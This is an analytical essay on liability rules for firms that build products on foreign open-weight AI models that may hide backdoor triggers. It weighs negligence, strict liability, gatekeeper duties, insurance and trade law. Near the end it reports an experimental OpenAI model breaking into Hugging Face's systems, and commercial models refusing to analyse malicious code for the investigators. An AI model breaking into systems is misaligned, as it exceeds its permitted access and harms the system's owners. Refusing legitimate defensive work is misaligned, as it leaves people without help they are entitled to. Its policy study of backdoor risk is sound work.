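If expected harm is €200,000 and a €50,000 test finds 30 per cent of hazards, the test prevents €60,000 of expected harm. That is €10,000 more than it costs, so Firm A should buy it. If the test finds only 10 per cent of hazards, it prevents €20,000 of expected harm and is not worth buying. The test breaks even at a detection rate of 25 per cent.

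Harvard's *Legal Theory*, an introduction to the economics of law, explains that people often weigh a precaution in this way, and courts do the same under Hand's test. A court applying Hand's test would not require a test that had a 10 per cent detection rate, so the victims would get nothing in negligence. Under strict liability, Firm A would still have to pay for all €10 million of harm if the hazard was present.

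Strict liability could change which model Firm A chooses, although it would not make the firm pay €50,000 for a test that avoids only €20,000 in expected harm. Suppose a paid model costs €120,000 more than the free one but has only a 0.5 per cent chance of a hazard. Its expected harm is €50,000, so its extra price and expected harm total €170,000, against €200,000 in expected harm for the free model. A strictly liable firm would choose the paid model, while a firm that was liable only for negligence, and did not have to test, would choose the free one.

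Negligence has a further weakness when tests are unreliable. Under Hand's test, Firm A should have tested even at a detection rate of 30 per cent. But victims generally have to show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the harm, and a test that misses 70 per cent of hazards probably would not have. If a court applied this rule strictly, Firm A could skip a worthwhile test and pay no damages.

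The sums also change if several firms use the same model. At a detection rate of 10 per cent, the €50,000 test is not worth buying for one firm, but it prevents €60,000 of harm if three firms with the same expected harm share the result, and €2 million if a hundred do. Liability alone may not lead any firm to buy the test, because each would rather wait for another to pay for it. This is a good argument for a public evaluator or a shared testing scheme, at least for the unaltered weights.

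Nobody knows the real figures. A 2 per cent chance may be far too high or too low for a given model, and the detection rate would be much higher for a published trigger than for an unknown one.

### Importers as gatekeepers

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people who could have prevented misconduct but neither committed it nor were its main beneficiaries. The standard examples are accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Kraakman set four conditions: penalties on the wrongdoer are inadequate, the gatekeeper lacks sufficient reasons of its own to intervene, it can reliably stop the misconduct whatever the wrongdoer does, and it can detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

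Penalties are inadequate against a developer that no court can reach, though much less so against one in California. Firm A has some reason of its own to intervene because it wants to keep its customers, but that reason is weaker when customers cannot tell that bad code came from the assistant.

The main difficulty is that Firm A cannot stop the developer from distributing the model. An auditor can block a company's share offering by refusing to sign its accounts, but a developer that gives away its model loses very little when one firm declines it. Firm B could still download the same weights. By declining the model, Firm A protects only its own customers. A large cloud host is a better gatekeeper because one decision by the host can affect thousands of customers.

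Kraakman was also writing about misconduct. If training produced a hidden behaviour by accident, there may be no wrongdoer to deter, and the argument for involving Firm A is only that it can prevent some harm.

Newer work points to two risks in relying on gatekeepers. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article on American securities law, finds that splitting the work among several firms leaves gaps. A host, Firm A and Firm B could likewise each assume that another had tested the model. The article suggests rules that compel gatekeepers to cooperate, and treats them somewhat like people who have jointly injured someone. *The New Gatekeepers* describes regulators that require firms to write inspection rights into their contracts and to punish business partners who break the rules. It warns that a badly designed scheme creates unaccountable private power. If three cloud hosts decided which models Europe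 could use, a developer that they wrongly rejected might have nowhere to appeal. Firm A has the opposite problem of too little power, because it has no contract in which to write an inspection right.

### Importers that cannot pay

A firm has little reason to worry about damages it could never pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who risks causing $100,000 of harm and treats the liability as if it were only $30,000. Such a person will take too little care and engage in too many risky activities. They will also buy too little insurance, because most of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

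Shavell shows that this problem is worse under strict liability than under negligence. In the invented example, suppose the test finds 30 per cent of hazards and the firm cares only about its average costs. If it is strictly liable, the test reduces its chance of having to pay from 2 per cent to 1.4 per cent. For that to be worth €50,000, the firm must have at least this much to lose:

€50,000 ÷ (0.30 × 0.02) ≈ €8.3 million

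Under negligence, buying the test removes its liability entirely, so the firm needs only:

€50,000 ÷ 0.02 = €2.5 million

A firm with €5 million would therefore test under a negligence rule but not under strict liability. This assumes that courts would hold an untested firm negligent even though the test would probably have missed the hazard. If they would not, the negligence rule loses its advantage. A small German company with €25,000 would not test under either rule, because its expected loss from the hazard is only €500.

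One remedy Shavell discusses is to make other parties liable too, which reduces risk to the extent that they have assets at stake and can control whoever causes the harm. Shavell had employers and parent companies in mind. Firm A may have assets, but it has no control over a developer it has never dealt with. Making Firm A liable could get the patient compensated without making the developer any more careful.

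Compulsory insurance would bring the firm's costs closer to the harm it risks causing. If the insurer can see how careful the firm is and sets the premium accordingly, the firm will also take proper care. If the insurer cannot see this, a fully insured firm may take less care than one risking its own money. An insurer could easily check whether Firm A had bought a test for an AI model, but would find it harder to judge how good the test was.

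*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes defendants who cannot pay from defendants who cannot be found, which economists have often treated as the same problem. The distinction is useful here because a foreign developer may have billions but be hard to reach. If it has a one-in-four chance of paying, a court could in theory restore its incentive to take care by awarding four times the damages. Larger awards would have no effect on a small integrator that ordinary damages would already bankrupt. An importer duty that moves liability from Alibaba, which the patient cannot reach, to a five-person company leaves the patient with a defendant who cannot pay.

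### Importers as regulators

*Keeping Imports Safe* (Bamberger and Guzman, 2008), written after the recalls of toxic toys, pet food and heparin, divides safety rules into those that govern how a firm makes a product and those that govern the finished product. American regulators can enforce the first kind at home but rarely abroad. In 2006, for example, the FDA made 1,222 quality inspections of drug plants in the United States and 15 in China.

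Bamberger and Guzman would therefore make American importers and sellers do the regulating. They would penalise these firms for dangerous goods regardless of what the firms knew or should have known. They concede that importers need not be to blame or especially good at promoting safety. Regulators would target importers mostly because they cannot reach anyone else. If ignorance were an excuse, importers could escape penalties by not finding out whether their goods were dangerous. This applies well to Firm A, which could then protect itself by never asking what its model was built from.

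They would also set higher penalties for imported goods than for domestic ones, to make up for the missing inspections. An importer that faced the full cost of the harm would look for the cheapest way to reduce it. It might buy the foreign producer, impose conditions by contract, inspect the goods, switch to a producer in a better-regulated country or give up the product. They count giving up the product as a success if regulators have set the penalties correctly.

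A firm that downloads a free model can test it, choose another or go without. It cannot realistically buy Alibaba or impose conditions on it, so it lacks the options that would change how Alibaba trains its models. Testing is also a poor substitute for supervising production. Bamberger and Guzman cite an American task force on drug imports that considered it a basic principle that testing cannot add quality to a finished drug. The same may be true of models, if the decisive choices are the developer's choices about training data.

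Their case for higher penalties depends on domestic producers already having to follow strict production rules. American drug makers do, but the United States has no comparable system for inspecting how AI companies train their models. The EU's AI Act formally applies the same rules to foreign and European developers, though they are harder to enforce abroad. This objection undermines most of the argument for making Firm A pay more because the model is foreign, but not the argument for holding it liable for the model.

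### Five ways to design the duty

A duty to verify requires a firm to make reasonable checks before it sells a product. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require this of software manufacturers from December 2027, including for free components. Such a duty may achieve little if nobody has to pay for failures. Bamberger and Guzman cite a 2007 survey by Larry Ponemon of firms that outsourced work with customer data. Of those surveyed, 56 per cent said their partners had lost data or had it stolen, but only 55 per cent said they evaluated a partner's data protection before hiring it.

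Under strict liability, as in the new EU Product Liability Directive, the firm decides which precautions are worthwhile, rather than following a prescribed list, and pays for the harm they don't prevent.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative if they have no office in the country and exceed certain thresholds, such as a million daily Korean users. The representative handles dealings with the government, including submitting records of safety measures, but does not have to compensate victims. The maximum fine for failing to appoint one is 30 million won, less than €20,000, which might not deter a large company. A small laboratory or an anonymous user who uploads an altered model would fall below the thresholds.

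In a paper on foreign manufacturers, Griswold and James of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that injured people who cannot serve a lawsuit on the producer can often sue an importer, distributor or retailer instead. This weakens the case for requiring foreign producers of goods to appoint representatives. The argument is less persuasive for AI models, which often have no importer.

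China has used a list of approved models. Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China generally have to file their models with the authorities after a security assessment. In a 2024 technical document, the country's cybersecurity standards committee told firms building on someone else's base model to use one that had already been filed. By the end of that year the authorities had approved hundreds of services, apparently none built openly on a foreign company's model.

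A list of approved models is only as reliable as the test for admission. The Chinese document called for a manual check of at least 1,000 questions, chosen from a prepared bank and mainly about forbidden content. Even 1,000 random prompts would usually miss a rare trigger. If courts treated a listed model as safe, the patient could be worse off than with no list.

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires the deployer of a high-risk system to compensate victims first, even if everyone followed the rules. The deployer can then claim the money back from the provider or developer if they have an agreement that allows it. Under a similar law, an American firm in DoorDash's position, with no agreement with its Chinese developers, would have nobody to claim from. The AI LEAD Act in the U.S. Senate would make the deployer pay only when the developer cannot. This would protect deployers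 better, but victims would first have to establish that the developer is out of reach.

The table applies each design to the hospital example, as if Germany had adopted it.

| Design | Effect on Firm A | Effect on the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to verify | Must test and keep records; has a defence if it does so properly | A somewhat lower risk of injury; no compensation from the duty itself |
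| Strict liability | Pays if the assistant was defective and caused the injury, however carefully it tested | A claim without proof of carelessness, if Firm A can pay |
| Local representative | Has someone to send questions to, if the developer is large enough | Perhaps an easier claim against the developer, but no new source of money |
| List of approved models | Has a simple choice, but loses access to unlisted models | Protection only from hazards that the entry test can find |
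| Deployer pays first | Reimburses Firm B if their contract says so, and probably cannot recover from the developer | A quick claim against Firm B if the assistant counts as high-risk, which it probably does not |

A verification duty and strict liability can work together. If a regulator enforces the duty, firms have to check for known hazards even when they are too poor to fear a lawsuit. Strict liability then covers harm from hazards the checks miss. Neither compensates an injured patient if the firm is insolvent, so the patient's position depends as much on compulsory insurance or a public fund as on the choice among these designs.

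### Would the duty break trade rules?

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) forbids countries from treating imports less favourably than similar domestic products. Bamberger and Guzman accept that the higher penalties they propose would probably break this rule. A foreign manufacturer that took all the same safety measures as an American rival would still pay more after an identical accident.

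Bamberger and Guzman rely on an exception for measures necessary to enforce lawful domestic rules. Judges at the World Trade Organization (WTO) decide what is necessary by weighing the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how far it restricts trade. Bamberger and Guzman argue that safety is a vital aim and that regulators have no better tool. They also accept that the exception does not apply if domestic safety already depends on rules about finished products and a government can apply the same rules to imports. This is close to the situation for AI models in the United States, so higher penalties for Chinese models would be hard to defend on safety grounds.

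GATT may not apply, because it covers goods and the WTO's members have never settled whether a downloaded file is a good. If it is a service, a separate agreement applies, which requires equal treatment only in the sectors where a country has promised it. A government could also invoke the national security exceptions, as the United States probably would.

Deciding which models are foreign would also be difficult. Bamberger and Guzman suggest borrowing the rules of origin from customs law, which may treat a product as Brazilian if, say, 35 per cent of its value was added in Brazil. But a free model has no price, so if Firm A downloads one and sells an assistant built on it, a customs officer could conclude that Firm A had added all the value in Germany and that the assistant was not an import.

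A government can avoid most of these problems by applying the same duty to every model that a firm did not train itself, wherever it came from. This would also cover hazards in domestic models, which an import-only duty would miss. The differences that Booz Allen found among Chinese models also suggest that nationality is a poor guide to risk. The remaining practical reason to treat foreign models differently is that the victim or Firm A can pursue a domestic, solvent developer, so there is less need to make another party liable in its place.

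### Open models and small firms

A duty on integrators could harm open-source development even if it didn't apply to open-source developers. An integrator that has to test every model it uses will probably prefer a few well-known ones that others have already tested. A university group with a good new model might then find no commercial users. Integrators could also pay for closed models whose developers offer a warranty, which would send more business to the largest AI companies.

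Small firms would suffer most, because a €50,000 test costs the same whether a product has ten customers or ten million. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that requiring firms to hold more assets or buy insurance can improve their decisions about risk, but may also exclude firms with few assets whose activities are worthwhile. Insurance is less likely than an asset requirement to exclude useful small firms. In the invented example, a company that could afford an annual premium might be unable to show that it had €10 million in the bank.

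In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose simpler compliance for small and medium-sized firms but would leave their liability unchanged. They also want the developer to test the base model in general use and the firm that modifies it to test the result in its own setting, and they propose a database of models and modifications. This would spare small firms from repeating the same tests. The arrangement depends on the developer taking part, which Firm A cannot count on, though a public evaluator could run the developer's tests for the most widely used open models.

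Their advice includes keeping a copy of the original model, which costs almost nothing. Investigators can then give the original and the fine-tuned model the same prompts to see whether a fault came from the developer or from the fine-tuning. Both Firm A and the developer would want that evidence if Firm A brought a claim against the developer.

Exempting small firms from liability altogether would be a mistake. Bamberger and Guzman warn that importers could split themselves into many small companies, each with few assets and a single product. They are somewhat reassured that distributing goods across a country usually requires a large business. This is not true of software, which a company with two employees and no warehouse can supply to a whole continent.

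### Duties that nobody could meet

Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, object to making one firm in an AI supply chain answer for risks it could neither know about nor control. They would keep the firm that uses the AI mainly responsible to the regulator, but also give developers and intermediaries duties based on what each contributed, knew and could have prevented.

This is a serious objection to fining Firm A for failing to find a trigger that no available test could find. A verification duty should therefore require particular steps, such as testing for published triggers and keeping records, rather than a guarantee that the model has no hidden triggers. The objection is weaker against making Firm A compensate the patient. If Firm A did everything possible and the patient was still hurt, one of them has to bear the loss. Firm A chose the model, earned money from it and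 could have insured itself, while the patient had probably never heard of the model.

Strict liability for undetectable hazards would raise the price of AI products without improving any particular test. Bamberger and Guzman would regard the higher price as useful information. In one of their examples, a Chinese heart drug is cheaper than an American one but more likely to be contaminated, and once the penalties cover the harm, buyers can choose between them. This reasoning requires a reasonably good estimate of the harm, which nobody can yet make for hidden behaviours. An early liability rule might therefore price some good models out of the market and barely affect some bad ones.

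### The House committees and their critics

The best-known proposals on foreign models come from a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China. Smalley reports that its recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and evaluating Chinese models systematically. The recommendations' headings cover building an American alternative, knowing which models companies run, sharing information about threats, punishing the copying of American models, and working with allies. None of the headings mentions compensation for people harmed by a model.

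A ban on models in federal contracts is easier to reconcile with trade law than a general ban, because GATT's equal-treatment rule exempts goods that governments buy for their own use. A ban that covered private power companies would be more likely to need the security exception. Either ban would protect the patient only if the hazardous model was Chinese and somebody could tell that it was.

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who supports the report, told Smalley that companies will always put a low initial price ahead of security. In Shavell's model, firms do the same when they do not expect to pay for the resulting harm. But the remedy this suggests is to make those firms pay, whichever country their AI model came from.

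The most relevant criticism of such restrictions predates the report. In September, Hall interviewed Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, for *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. Stoica doubts that American restrictions can stop powerful models from spreading, because malicious users would get an equivalent model elsewhere. This objection has less force against a duty on Airbnb or Firm A, which have customers and assets and would mostly obey the law. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an agent has permission to do. Hugging Face distributes open models and so has an interest in drawing attention away from them, but Ghosh's point still supports a duty on integrators, who build that system.

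Hall also describes a case in which a ban could have done harm. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems this summer, Hugging Face first used commercial American models to investigate. They refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead. A duty to test would have allowed this, perhaps with an emergency exemption, but a list of approved models might not have.

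Other proposals would give firms a better alternative. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says the investigation also asked whether American policy leaves companies to choose between expensive domestic models and cheap Chinese ones. According to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), a bill that moved forward in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In the invented example, a safer model at no extra cost would remove Firm A's main reason for taking the riskier one, and nobody would need to sue. But Congress would have to show that the subsidised model was safer, and Firm A would still need to test what it built with that model.
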